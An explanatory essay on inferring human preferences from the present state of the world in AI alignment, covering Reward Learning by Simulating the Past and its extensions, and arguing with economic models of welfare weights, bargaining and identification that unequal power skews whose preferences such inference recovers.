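# Unequal power and whose preferences the existing world reflects

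## What does it mean to infer values from the state of the world?

Status-quo inference means working out what people value from the present state of the world, on the assumption that they shaped it to suit themselves. It matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, because people find it very hard to write down everything they care about, and their surroundings already contain a lot of evidence about it. Economists and political scientists sometimes infer a society's values in the same way from its prices, taxes or long-lived customs. But people had very unequal power to shape the world, so the inferred values may mostly be those of the wealthy and powerful.

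The standard example in AI is a vase. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door. She forgets to mention a vase in the way, so a robot that follows only her instruction walks into it. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and vases break easily and stay broken. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now. The robot can therefore treat the intact vase as evidence that she wants it intact. More generally, Shah and colleagues argue that where humans have been acting, "the state of the environment is already optimized for what humans want".

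### Reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, and the designer usually has to write it. Anything the designer leaves out has no effect on the reward. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021), a plain-language account of later work, gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded every time it sweeps up trash and so might dump the trash back out to sweep it up again. The designer would have to list what the robot should not do as well as what it should, and the list of things not to do is much longer.

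Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) observes a person's actions and searches for a reward function that would make them sensible. If Alice always takes the long way round a vase, a reward function that penalises broken vases explains her path better than one that ignores them. IRL assumes that the person acts approximately optimally, so it only works if behaviour tracks preference fairly closely. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) calls this assumption a big limitation when the person is still learning how to get what she wants. For such people, the paper proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that other guarantees are impossible.

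Ordinary IRL needs a record of what the person did. Shah and colleagues drop that requirement. Their robot has only a single snapshot of the room at the moment it starts work, and never sees Alice move.

### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), starts by describing each state *s* with a short list of features, *f(s)*. In the vase room these are the number of broken vases, whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and whether she is at each of the doors. The reward is linear in the features:

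r(s) = θ · f(s)

Here θ is a list of weights, one per feature, and inferring what Alice wants means finding θ. A large negative weight on broken vases shows that she minds breakage a lot.

RLSP also needs a model of how Alice acts, given θ. It assumes she is noisily rational (Boltzmann-rational), meaning that she chooses an action *a* with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is roughly the total reward she can expect after taking that action. Her behaviour therefore reflects large differences in expected reward more clearly than small ones. If two options have Q values that differ by 0.1, she picks the better one about 52% of the time. If they differ by 5, she picks it more than 99% of the time.

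The robot doesn't know what Alice did, only where things ended up. So it considers every past of a given length T that could have led to the state it observes, s₀, and adds up their probabilities:

p(s₀ | θ) = sum, over all pasts that end in s₀, of p(past | θ)

The probability of each past is the probability that Alice would have made those choices if her weights were θ, multiplied by the probability that the world would have responded as it did. The robot therefore needs a good model of how the world works. Unless it knows that vases break easily and stay broken, it can't infer anything about Alice's values from an intact vase.

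RLSP then picks the θ that makes the observed state most likely. It gets there by gradient ascent, which means nudging the weights again and again in whichever direction raises p(s₀ | θ). Each nudge is an average over the possible pasts, with the more plausible pasts counting for more. (In their experiments, Shah and colleagues also put a bell-curve prior on the weights.)

Suppose that if Alice doesn't care about the vase, she has a one in ten chance of breaking it each day. The chance that it is still intact after thirty days is then 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, whereas if she is careful it will almost always be intact. An intact vase is therefore about 24 times as likely if she is careful as if she doesn't care. The room would look the same whether Alice likes or dislikes walking on carpets, so that ratio is 1 to 1 and the robot should learn nothing about her preference.

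The inferred reward isn't much use alone. RLSP assumes that Alice reached s₀ while pursuing her goals, so the inferred reward will very likely rank s₀ as the best state, and a robot that starts there and maximises that reward will tend to do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add the inferred weights to those of the stated instruction, with a factor λ that sets the balance: θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec. This gives the robot a reason to act on the instruction while accounting for preferences the instruction left out.

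### What the method got right and wrong

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds (small simulated rooms made of squares) and compared it with three other policies. The simplest only follows the stated instruction. The deviation penalty punishes any change from the starting state's features. Relative reachability punishes the robot for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

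| Environment | Instruction only | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase in the path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apple collection | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, instruction mentions the train | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
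| Batteries, instruction omits the train | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The deviation penalty absurdly leads the robot to break the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP puts no weight on the train's location, since Alice's preferences don't help explain where a moving train is.

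In the apple environment, the robot gets no instruction. It sees two apples in a basket that started empty, infers that Alice wants apples in baskets, and picks more. Neither penalty can produce this behaviour, because a penalty for change never gives the robot a reason to act.

In the battery case, one of two batteries is missing and the train is still running. RLSP infers both that Alice wants the train to run and that she doesn't want batteries. The second inference is presumably wrong, but someone who disliked batteries would leave the room in almost the same state as someone who wanted a working train. The robot still behaves well, because putting the remaining battery in the train satisfies both preferences.

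RLSP fails only on the far-away vase, which stands on the robot's route but nowhere near the route Alice would have taken. She never had an occasion to break it, so its survival is no evidence about her wishes, and the robot walks through it. The cruder penalties avoid the vase because they don't depend on what Alice did. When Shah and colleagues stopped telling the robot where Alice had started and let it consider every starting point, it avoided the vase, because Alice passed near the vase in some of the pasts it considered. The method therefore learns only about things that the people in its model of the past could have affected.

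They built these rooms to show the method's properties, coded the features by hand and gave the robot a perfect model of the world. The table therefore shows that the inference can work, but it gives little evidence of how often it would work in a real house.

### How long has the vase been standing there?

RLSP has to assume some length T for the past. If T is shorter than the time Alice has really been acting, the robot does worse, because one or two actions could have served almost any goal. If T is too long, the robot still learns correctly what not to do. The longer the robot thinks a vase has stood unbroken in a room where Alice could have broken it, the stronger the evidence that she wanted it whole. In the invented example above, a hundred days instead of thirty would raise the odds from 24:1 to more than 30,000:1.

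For goals that take effort, a long past has the opposite effect. If Alice has collected only two apples in 100 time steps, the robot concludes that she can't have cared much about apples, because she had time to collect many more. Shah and colleagues found that this inference lowered the robot's performance in the apple environment. At worst, a wrong T reduced performance to about what the robot would have achieved with the instruction alone, though they warn that this may be specific to gridworlds.

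Neither half of this result applies well to a society. Whatever has lasted looks wanted, and whatever people have failed to get looks unimportant to them. A longer history strengthens the first inference. These inferences are reasonable for Alice, who could have broken the vase or picked more apples on any day, but much less reasonable for someone who had no way to do either.

### What its inventors claimed for it

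Shah and colleagues say in the paper that their assumptions are unrealistic and that they want to draw attention to a neglected source of information. They note that the inferred reward will usually favour the status quo and so conflict with instructions to change something, and they suggest that the robot should perhaps tell Alice about such conflicts and ask her what to do. They also point out that people benefit from some things that nobody arranged. RLSP wouldn't infer that humans want oxygen in the atmosphere, for example, because human action didn't put it there. Shah did not mean the inferred preferences to serve as a utility function, a complete score for an AI system to maximise. Without a good model of people's mistakes, a system that maximised the inferred preferences couldn't do better than people already do, and would mostly leave things as they are.

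RLSP also enumerates every possible past, which is infeasible outside tiny environments. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced Deep RLSP, which samples possible pasts instead. It trains one neural network to predict which action led to the current state and another to predict which state came before, then alternates between them to simulate backwards in time. It also learns its own features. The paper tested it on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. From a single snapshot of a running "cheetah", Deep RLSP learned to run forward, earning about a third as much reward as a policy trained on the true reward function (4,591 against 13,236).

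That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a much simpler method that just rewards states resembling the snapshot scored 6,466 on the same task, though scores varied a lot between runs. The better evidence for simulating the past comes from a harder skill, balancing on the front leg. Given one snapshot of the cheetah doing this, Deep RLSP learned roughly to balance, while the simpler method produced nothing like it. Lindner and colleagues judged this by watching videos, because there was no true reward to measure against.

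They also describe a case that no number of snapshots would settle. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, the mess is poor evidence of how clean he would like it to be. The robot has to distinguish what the user chose from what the user couldn't control.

### One human, or many

All of this assumes that only one person acts in the environment. Lindner and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. They note that in any realistic environment many people act at once, each constrained by the others, and that learning from the result will probably require new algorithms.

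Researchers in household robotics have applied the idea of learning from how objects are arranged, but for one user at a time. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot infers where to put new objects partly from where the user has already put others. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) has the same single-user structure, with each test case pairing one user with one environment.

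Work on social norms comes closer to the case of many people. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a newcomer watches three experienced agents, a "cleaner", a "farmer" and an "egalitarian", and tries to learn the norms that all three hold. Newcomers saw behaviour over time rather than a single snapshot, but they still made mistakes. The agents cleaned their river regularly, so nobody ever moved about while it was more than 55% dirty. Newcomers sometimes concluded that moving about in that condition was forbidden, when the situation had never come up.

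Shah and colleagues sketched a way to include more people. One could treat the environment as the work of several humans with different goals, and split the inferred reward into a part they all share ("don't break vases") and a part that varies with each person's task ("go to the black door"). The robot would keep the shared part and drop the rest. This seems to me the right design for vases, since almost everyone wants them whole.

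It is less clear how the split would handle things that people disagree about. Suppose two people share a flat, but only one of them has the code for the thermostat, which has been set to 17 degrees all winter. A robot that assumes there is only one human infers a firm wish for 17 degrees. A robot that assumes there are two humans with equal access to the thermostat infers that both are content, which is worse, because it attributes a preference to the person without the code that she may not have. To get this right, the robot would need to know who could change the setting.

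Power here means a person's or group's ability to move outcomes towards what they prefer, whether through money, votes, office, organisation or force. RLSP has no term for power, and its model contains only one person, Alice, so nobody can have more or less power than she does.

Shah has discussed a case where the omission shows. The host of the podcast TalkRL pointed out to him that the world contains hunger, which nobody wants a robot to copy. Shah replied that a robot would see trucks and cargo ships carrying food to people and would infer that humans care about eating. It might also infer that Western countries care a great deal about feeding their own citizens and only a little about feeding anyone else. He granted that this may not be the lesson one wanted, but thought it was in some sense an accurate reading of what those countries care about, judging by their actions. But this reading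 treats the countries as the agents. Hungry people elsewhere also have preferences about food, presumably strong ones, but few means to act on them.

The small weight in Shah's example resembles what economists call a welfare weight, the number by which an analyst multiplies one person's gain when adding up gains and losses across people. Any inference of this kind raises two questions. The first is whose preferences it recovers when people of unequal power shaped the world. Under some conditions, the answer is a weighted sum of everyone's preferences, with more weight on those of the powerful. The second is whether anyone can correct wrong weights using the same evidence, or whether the correction has to come from somewhere else.

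## What does the inference return when people of unequal power shaped the world?

A learner that assumes a single human shaped the world recovers roughly a weighted sum of everyone's preferences, usually with larger weights for the powerful, if two conditions hold. First, the outcome must be Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Second, the set of possible utilities must be convex. A utility is a number for how well an outcome satisfies a person's preferences, so each possible outcome gives a combination of utilities, one per person. The set of these combinations is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

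When both conditions hold, there are non-negative weights, at least one of them positive, for which the outcome maximises

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where uᵢ is the utility of person i and wᵢ is her weight. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, describe this result as well known and cite a standard graduate textbook for it, by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green.

### Where the weights come from

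The proof is geometric, and *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) gives a short version for two groups. Each outcome is a point, with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. For any efficient outcome, the region of points that are strictly better for both A and B contains no attainable point, since otherwise the outcome wouldn't be efficient. This region and the set of attainable points are both convex, and a straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap.

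This line runs through the chosen outcome, and its slope gives the weights. Every point on the line has the same weighted sum, and no attainable point has a higher one. Neither weight can be negative, because the shaded region extends upwards and to the right without limit. A negative weight would give some shaded points a lower weighted sum than the chosen outcome, which would put them on the wrong side of the line.

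Suppose that A and B can reach any pair of utilities for which u_A² + u_B² is at most 100. The pair (8, 6) is efficient, and it maximizes the weighted sum of utilities when the weights are in the ratio 8 to 6. With weights of 8 and 6, the sum is 8 × 8 + 6 × 6 = 100 at (8, 6), 96 at (6, 8), and below 100 at every other attainable point. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.57 for A and 0.43 for B. These are implied weights, the welfare weights that would make the observed outcome the best choice. A and B need not have agreed on them or even thought about them.

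Suppose there are only three options, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The third is efficient, but no weights select it, because one of the other two always scores at least 5. This set isn't convex. If A and B could toss a coin between the first two options, each would expect 5, and (4, 4) would no longer be efficient. Che and colleagues consider convexity a mild assumption and note that lotteries over outcomes help to secure it. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) obtain convexity for a machine that serves two people by letting it choose its policy at random. But societies seldom use lotteries for large, indivisible choices, such as where to put an airport, so convexity may well fail in those cases.

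The theorem also allows a weight of zero. If B's weight is zero, all the outcomes that are best for A tie, including some that leave B badly off without benefiting A. Che and colleagues therefore describe efficient outcomes as the result of several rounds of maximisation. In the first round, only A might count. Later rounds choose among the outcomes that survived, and by the last round everyone has a positive weight. In a society with one dominant group, this would mean that other people get what they want only where the dominant group is indifferent.

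### From the group's weights to the robot's reward

In the previous section's algorithm, the reward is linear in θ, which lists how much a person cares about each feature. If A's preferences are θ_A and B's are θ_B, then a group that maximises the weighted sum of their rewards behaves exactly like one person with the preferences

θ = w_A θ_A + w_B θ_B

A learner that assumes there is only one human will estimate a single θ. With enough evidence, that θ will roughly match the blend of A's and B's preferences. The match is only rough because people act noisily and one snapshot gives little evidence about most features. Neither A nor B need hold these blended preferences, so the estimate may describe a person who doesn't exist.

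The formula looks like the utilitarian formula for social welfare, which could give it more moral authority than it deserves. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a planner who follows expected utility theory, and who agrees with every unanimous preference, must maximise some weighted sum of individual utilities. But *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) points out that his theorem doesn't fix the weights. They need not be equal or match the share of the population that holds each preference. A learner could return a sum of Harsanyi's form that gives most people almost no weight.

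### Does a group act like one planner?

The theorem supplies weights for one outcome at a time, but the learner treats the present state as the result of a long series of choices by one person with fixed preferences. That assumption fits a group only if the group chose efficiently throughout, with the same weights each time.

Economists who study families often deliberately assume efficiency. In the "collective model", which Chiappori introduced in 1988, members of a household reach an efficient outcome and so maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children* (2025) uses this model and interprets each member's weight as bargaining power, without assuming anything about how the members bargain. The argument for efficiency is that people have a reason to find changes that would make them all better off, and members of a household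 can presumably find such changes more easily than strangers can.

The evidence is less favourable to the assumption that people allocate resources efficiently. *Intra-Household Management of Joint Resources* (2021) reports that Udry (1996) found that farming households in Burkina Faso did not do so, and that later research has supported his finding. If people who share a farm don't allocate resources efficiently, it is a strong assumption to make about a whole country, although countries have courts and enforceable contracts that can help.

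The weights also seem to change over time. *Identification of Time-Varying Transformation Models with Fixed Effects* (2020) describes work by Lise and Yamada (2019), who followed the consumption of Japanese households over many years and found that the weights changed. A learner that assumed fixed weights would merge periods in which different people had more power.

Even when people have equal power, the weights on their preferences may need to change. In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Before they see it, both prefer a policy that gives the whole cake to whoever guessed right, because each expects 27 from that policy and only 20 from an equal split. Critch and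 Russell prove that a robot can't carry out this policy by applying fixed weights once it has seen the cake. The weights have to shift towards the person whose predictions turned out better.

Suppose a learner arrives afterwards and finds Alice with a whole red cake. With fixed weights, giving her everything is best only if her weight is at least two thirds. The learner would infer that Alice counted for at least twice as much as Bob, although they started as equals and she won a bet.

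### A dam that only one person wants

The rest of the section uses invented figures unless it names a source. Suppose that a dam is worth +1 to A and −2 to B, and that not building it is worth 0 to both. If A's weight is 0.8 and B's is 0.2, the weighted sum is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = +0.4

This is above zero, so the group builds the dam. With equal weights the sum would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, and the group would leave the river alone. Because dams take years of deliberate effort, a learner that assumes a single human shaped the world infers from this dam that people want dams. If it then helps plan the next valley, it will favour another dam.

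The learner can't see how close the decision was. Any weight above two thirds for A would have produced the same dam, so the dam shows only that A's weight was probably at least that large. And it shows this much only to someone who already knows what the dam is worth to each person. (Whether anyone could work out both the weights and the strength of the preferences is a separate problem.)

The example assumes that B has nothing to offer A, or no way to enforce a deal. B loses twice as much as A gains, so if the figures were in money and a deal were possible, B could pay A 1.5 to leave the river alone, and both would be 0.5 better off than with the dam. When such payments are possible, building the dam is inefficient, and two people who bargained freely wouldn't build it. The assumption is realistic for many of the people whom dams have displaced, but it means the example depends on B's lack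 of means as well as on B's low weight.

### Where power makes no difference

Now suppose that A and B both assign −1 to a broken vase. Any weights that add up to 1 give a weighted sum of −1, so a learner gets the right answer even if it leaves B out or uses the wrong weights.

| Feature | A's value | B's value | Sum with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Sum with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
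| Broken vase | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Polluted well | −1 | −3 | −1.4 | −2 |
| Dam | +1 | −2 | +0.4 | −0.5 |

The objection about power therefore applies only where interests conflict. This counts in favour of status-quo inference as its inventors meant it, because a household robot mostly needs to know that people don't want it to smash, burn or flood things, and rich and poor people agree about that. Shah and colleagues suggested that a robot might keep only the preferences that everyone in an environment shares. Unequal power can't distort those preferences if they really are shared.

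In the case of the polluted well, both people dislike the pollution, so no choice of weights could make a learner think that people want it. But power can still affect whether the well is cleaned. Suppose cleaning it would impose a burden of 1.7 on each person. With equal weights, the benefit of 2 exceeds the burden, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the benefit is only 1.4 and the well stays dirty. Power matters here because A and B disagree about whether removing the pollution is worth the trouble, even though they agree that it is bad. Many political conflicts are similar. Hardly anyone is in favour of disease or dangerous roads, but people differ a lot in how much they would give up to reduce them.

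### Outcomes that nobody wanted

If the outcome is inefficient, the weighted-sum picture fails altogether. Suppose two fishers, A and B, share a sea and each can either hold back or overfish. The first number in each cell is A's utility and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B overfishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A overfishes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 more by overfishing, whatever the other does, so both overfish and end up with 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. No weights, however unequal, make this the best outcome. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum is 1 when both overfish and 3 when both hold back.

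A single-human learner won't detect that anything is wrong. It can pick any θ that makes an empty sea likely, even one that isn't a blend of what A and B actually want. One person who controlled all the boats could easily have left the fish alone, so the learner infers that people want the sea empty, or at best that they care about today's catch and not next year's. A robot that acted on this inference would help wipe out the remaining fish.

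Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, found the same error in an existing method for large populations. A mean field game is a model of very many identical agents, in which each agent responds only to the overall distribution of the others. The existing method treats the population as though a central controller were maximising its average reward. Chen and colleagues show that this works only if the agents are fully cooperative. Otherwise the population may settle in a Nash equilibrium, where each agent does the best it can given what the others do, even though everyone might do better if they all changed together. The method then tends to return a false reward function, under which the equilibrium would have been the best outcome for the group.

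They tested this on five simulated populations of 100 agents each. In the two cooperative populations, the existing method did about as well as their own method, which infers an individual agent's reward, but the existing method needed more data. In the three non-cooperative ones (about investment in product quality, the spread of malware, and a version of rock-paper-scissors), their method came close to the behaviour that the true reward would produce, and the existing method was further from it. All the agents were identical and had equal power, so treating a population as a single agent can give the wrong answer even without differences in power.

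*On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (2023) repeats the warning about bias. *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026) covers the cooperative case. Chen and colleagues designed their individual-level method for both kinds of population, so nobody has to decide beforehand which kind they have. But the method requires records of what each agent did over time, which a snapshot of an empty sea doesn't contain.

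### How much of the real sea is like this?

Fisheries are a good test of the fishers' dilemma because researchers have measured them for a long time. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) classified 62.4% of fish stocks as biologically sustainable in 2023, down from 64.5% in 2021 (Ozturhan, *Habitat loss, pollution, climate change among top threats to world fisheries*, 2026). The share varies widely by region. A 2025 FAO review of data from 2,570 stocks found that fleets fish more than 85% of stocks sustainably along the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada and around Australia and New Zealand, but overfish more than half off northwest Africa, from Morocco to the Gulf of Guinea (ScienceAfrica, *Overexploitation Depleting Fish Stocks, Sustainable Management Crucial*).

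If the difference in fish stocks reflected preferences, people around the Gulf of Guinea would care much less than Australians about whether any fish are left. The difference much more plausibly lies in who can enforce a catch limit. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC, 2026), which certifies fisheries and so has some interest in the conclusion, observes that effectively managed fisheries tend to have healthy stocks. The regions also differ in wealth and much else, so the comparison doesn't prove that management is the cause.

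A depleted fish stock can also reflect unequal weights, as the dam does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A fleet that empties one stretch of coast and moves on to the next may gain while the people who live along the first lose their food. An observer who saw only the number of fish left couldn't tell whether everyone had lost or someone had gained.

### Power as a better fallback

Even when an outcome is efficient, the weights can fail to show the power behind it. Suppose that A and B can share 10 units if they agree on a split. If they don't agree, A gets 4 from somewhere else and B gets nothing. These amounts are their fallbacks. John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers choose the split with the largest product of gains over their fallbacks. If A receives x, the product is

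(x − 4)(10 − x)

This is largest at x = 7, so A gets 7 and B gets 3. Each gains 3 compared with no deal. If both fallbacks had been zero, each would have received 5.

A's better fallback is a form of power, but it doesn't appear in the implied weights. Every split adds up to 10, so with equal weights every split scores the same. With unequal weights, the best choice would be to give all 10 units to the person with the larger weight. Only equal weights are therefore consistent with 7 and 3, and they are just as consistent with 5 and 5. A single-human learner might do worse. If it treats people as noisily rational, it can explain the uneven split by inferring that "Alice" slightly prefers A to have the units, mistaking A's bargaining position for a preference.

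In a more general version of Nash's rule, each person's gain has an exponent that stands for her bargaining power. Che and colleagues show that, at the solution, this power is proportional to her implied weight multiplied by her gain over the fallback. In the example, both weights are equal and both gains are 3, so A and B have equal bargaining power and only their fallbacks differ. But an analyst who didn't know about A's 4 units and assumed that both fallbacks were zero would put the gains at 7 and 3. The same formula would then give A 70% of the bargaining power, and both accounts would fit the split perfectly.

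The weights stay equal here because the attainable splits form a straight line. If they form a curve, as they do when extra units matter less to someone who already has many, a better fallback usually shifts the implied weights too. Household economists often think of fallbacks this way. *Does personality affect the allocation of resources within households?* (2023) notes that changes in people's outside options can change their bargaining power within the household. So whether a fallback affects the implied weights depends partly on how the analyst measures utility.

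A fallback is also difficult to observe. The people who made the deal never walked away from it, so the world contains the 7 and 3 they agreed on but not A's fallback of 4. A might have had that fallback because she was more skilled, or because her grandparents took land from B's grandparents, and the learner would see the same split in either case.

### Care under threat

Coercion makes even one person's behaviour hard to interpret. Suppose a servant has dusted a vase every day for twenty years without breaking it, and the master beats servants who break things. The servant had thousands of chances to break the vase, so the algorithm in the previous section would treat the intact vase as very strong evidence that the servant cares a great deal about it.

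Two servants with different preferences would have behaved this way. One assigns a reward of −5 to a broken vase. The other assigns 0 to a broken vase and −5 to a beating, and knows that a beating always follows a broken vase. For both, the expected reward of being careful is 5 higher than that of being careless, so a noisily rational servant of either kind is careful more than 99% of the time. The intact vase is equally likely in both cases, so it is no evidence about which servant lives in the house. Watching more years of dusting wouldn't help. Adding "beatings" to the robot's list of features wouldn't help much either, because a threat that works rarely has to be carried out, and the robot may find no trace of a beating.

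The mistaken inference is harmless as long as the robot only has to avoid the vase and the master stays in charge. The master wants the vase whole, the servant wants to avoid a beating, and a robot that walks around the vase satisfies them both. The mistake starts to matter when the robot uses what it has learned to do something for the servant. If the master dies and leaves her the house, a robot that had read her behaviour as love of vases would go on protecting them on her behalf, and might buy her more, although she might prefer to sell or break them all.

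## Can power be told apart from strength of preference?

Outcomes alone can't show whether a group got its way because it had more power than its opponents or because it cared more. Both explanations can fit every decision on record.

In the dam example, multiplying weight by utility gives A a contribution of 0.8 × 1 = +0.8 to the weighted sum and B a contribution of 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4. Equal weights produce the same contributions if A gains 1.6 and B loses 0.8:

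0.5 × 1.6 = +0.8 and 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.4

In the first account, A is powerful and gets a dam that harms B twice as much as it benefits her. In the second, A and B count equally, and A cares twice as much as B. The decision depends only on the product of each person's weight and utility, so multiplying a person's utilities by a positive number and dividing her weight by the same number leaves every decision unchanged.

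If the rescaling covers everything that A and B care about, the two accounts imply the same choice about every dam, road and well, so no amount of data can show which account is right. Economists call this a failure of identification.

A learner could use either account to predict the next dam. The difference matters when someone tries to correct for unequal power by giving everyone the same weight. In the first account, the correction lowers the total to −0.5, so the dam was a mistake. In the second, the weights were already equal, so the total stays at +0.4 and the dam was the right choice.

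Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey give an example with two equally large populations that must choose between options *a* and *b*. In the first population 90% prefer *a*, and in the second 70% prefer *b*. If every preference has a strength of 1, *a* wins, with a total of (0.9 − 0.1) + (0.3 − 0.7) = +0.4. If people in the second population care three times as much, the total is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and *b* wins. Each person would make the same choice in both cases, so no record of individual choices could show which case is real.

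### What does Harsanyi's sum add up?

The same ambiguity underlies a long dispute about the weighted sum of utilities in Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi derived utilities from people's choices between gambles, using a method of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If B is indifferent between keeping her field for certain and tossing a coin for a bigger field or none, her field's utility is halfway between the utility of the bigger field and that of having none. B's choices therefore show how large one of her gains is relative to another, but not relative to A's gains, because she would make the same choices if all her utilities were ten times larger.

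In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts that this limits what Harsanyi proved. His formula is a plain sum, with everyone apparently counted equally, only after someone has picked a suitable scale for each person, and the scales can hide any weights. For example, anyone could remove the weights from the dam's sum by declaring that A's utility was 0.8 all along and B's was −0.4. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, a chapter first published in 1991, Weymark (2012) accordingly describes both of Harsanyi's main theorems as results about "weighted utilitarian" rules.

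The economist Amartya Sen raised a separate objection, which Weymark formalised. Even within one life, utilities taken from gambles may not measure wellbeing. B's gambles might imply that losing her house is twice as bad for her as losing her field, when it is really five times as bad and she just likes risk. Harsanyi thought it pointless to add up these utilities while refusing to call them welfare, and called this a "camouflage operation". Greaves defends him, arguing that "wellbeing" had no exact scale before decision theory offered one, so the disagreement is mostly about the meaning of a word. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark later granted that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but didn't think it made a compelling moral case for utilitarianism.

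Greaves's defence only concerns comparisons within one person's life. Judging that one person's gain is larger than another's requires an interpersonal comparison, and Greaves and Lederman explain why preferences alone don't seem to support one in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016). Each person has her own ranking of outcomes, and nothing in one ranking connects it to another. Harsanyi proposed asking people whether they would rather be one person in one situation or another person in a different situation. Greaves and Lederman argue that this tends either to override people's preferences about their own lives or to leave most comparisons unsettled, and that the ways around both problems have odd consequences.

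They also think it implausible that no such comparisons are true. Someone who gives $5 towards a mosquito net surely loses less than the child who sleeps under it can expect to gain. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, builds a theory on rough judgements of this kind. Almost anyone can tell that two comfortable people are both better off than someone dying of haemorrhagic fever, even though nobody may be able to tell which of the two is happier. He shows that even very weak assumptions about such comparisons can narrow the efficient outcomes to a fairly small set.

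Rough comparisons can settle the case of the dam too. Suppose A gains 1 on her own scale, B loses 2 on hers, and one of A's units is worth *k* of B's. With equal weights, the dam is worth *k* − 2 in B's units, so an observer who knows only that *k* is between 0.5 and 1.5 can reject the dam. The account in which A cares twice as much as B requires *k* = 4. That would be hard to believe if A wanted a boating lake and B lost her home, but much easier if A needed the water to live.

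### Goals and errors in one person

The AI paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a related result about individuals. It models a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour, even if an observer knows what she would do in every situation. Someone who eats cake every day may love cake and plan well. She may hate cake and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what she wants. Or she may want nothing at all and eat cake out of habit.

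Scientists often choose between such explanations by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The explanation with hatred of cake and backwards planning is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only puts a minus sign in front of both parts. The explanation from pure habit is probably simpler than the sensible one, which has to describe people's actual biases in detail. (Their argument for this last claim is informal.)

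People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't supply. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Groups raise the same kind of difficulty, since we can observe only the combined effect of power and strength of preference. Favoring simple explanations could make the problem worse, because the simplest assumption about power is that everyone has the same amount, and then every victory of the powerful looks like evidence of strong preference.

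The group's problem is milder in one respect. If A and B choose sensibly for themselves and no weight is negative, an observer won't mistake A's wish for a dam for a dislike of dams. The observer lacks only one positive number per person, which sets the scale of that person's utilities. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that doubling all of one person's rewards leaves her preferences unchanged. But doubling A's rewards and leaving B's alone can change which choice is best for the two of them. The group's problem would therefore remain even if everyone were perfectly rational and the observer knew how each person ranked every outcome and every gamble.

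### Assumptions that would separate them

One way to get a common scale is to set each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. This assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally to everyone, so a person who would be mildly annoyed by the wrong choice counts as much as one who would lose her home. With only two options, everyone's stake is 1 and the method just counts how many people prefer each option. With more than two, the result depends on which options are listed. Suppose the dam is worth 1 to A and no dam is worth 0, so her stake in the dam is 1. If an airport next to her house, worth −9 to her, is added to the list, her stake in the dam shrinks to 0.1, although she wants it as much as before.

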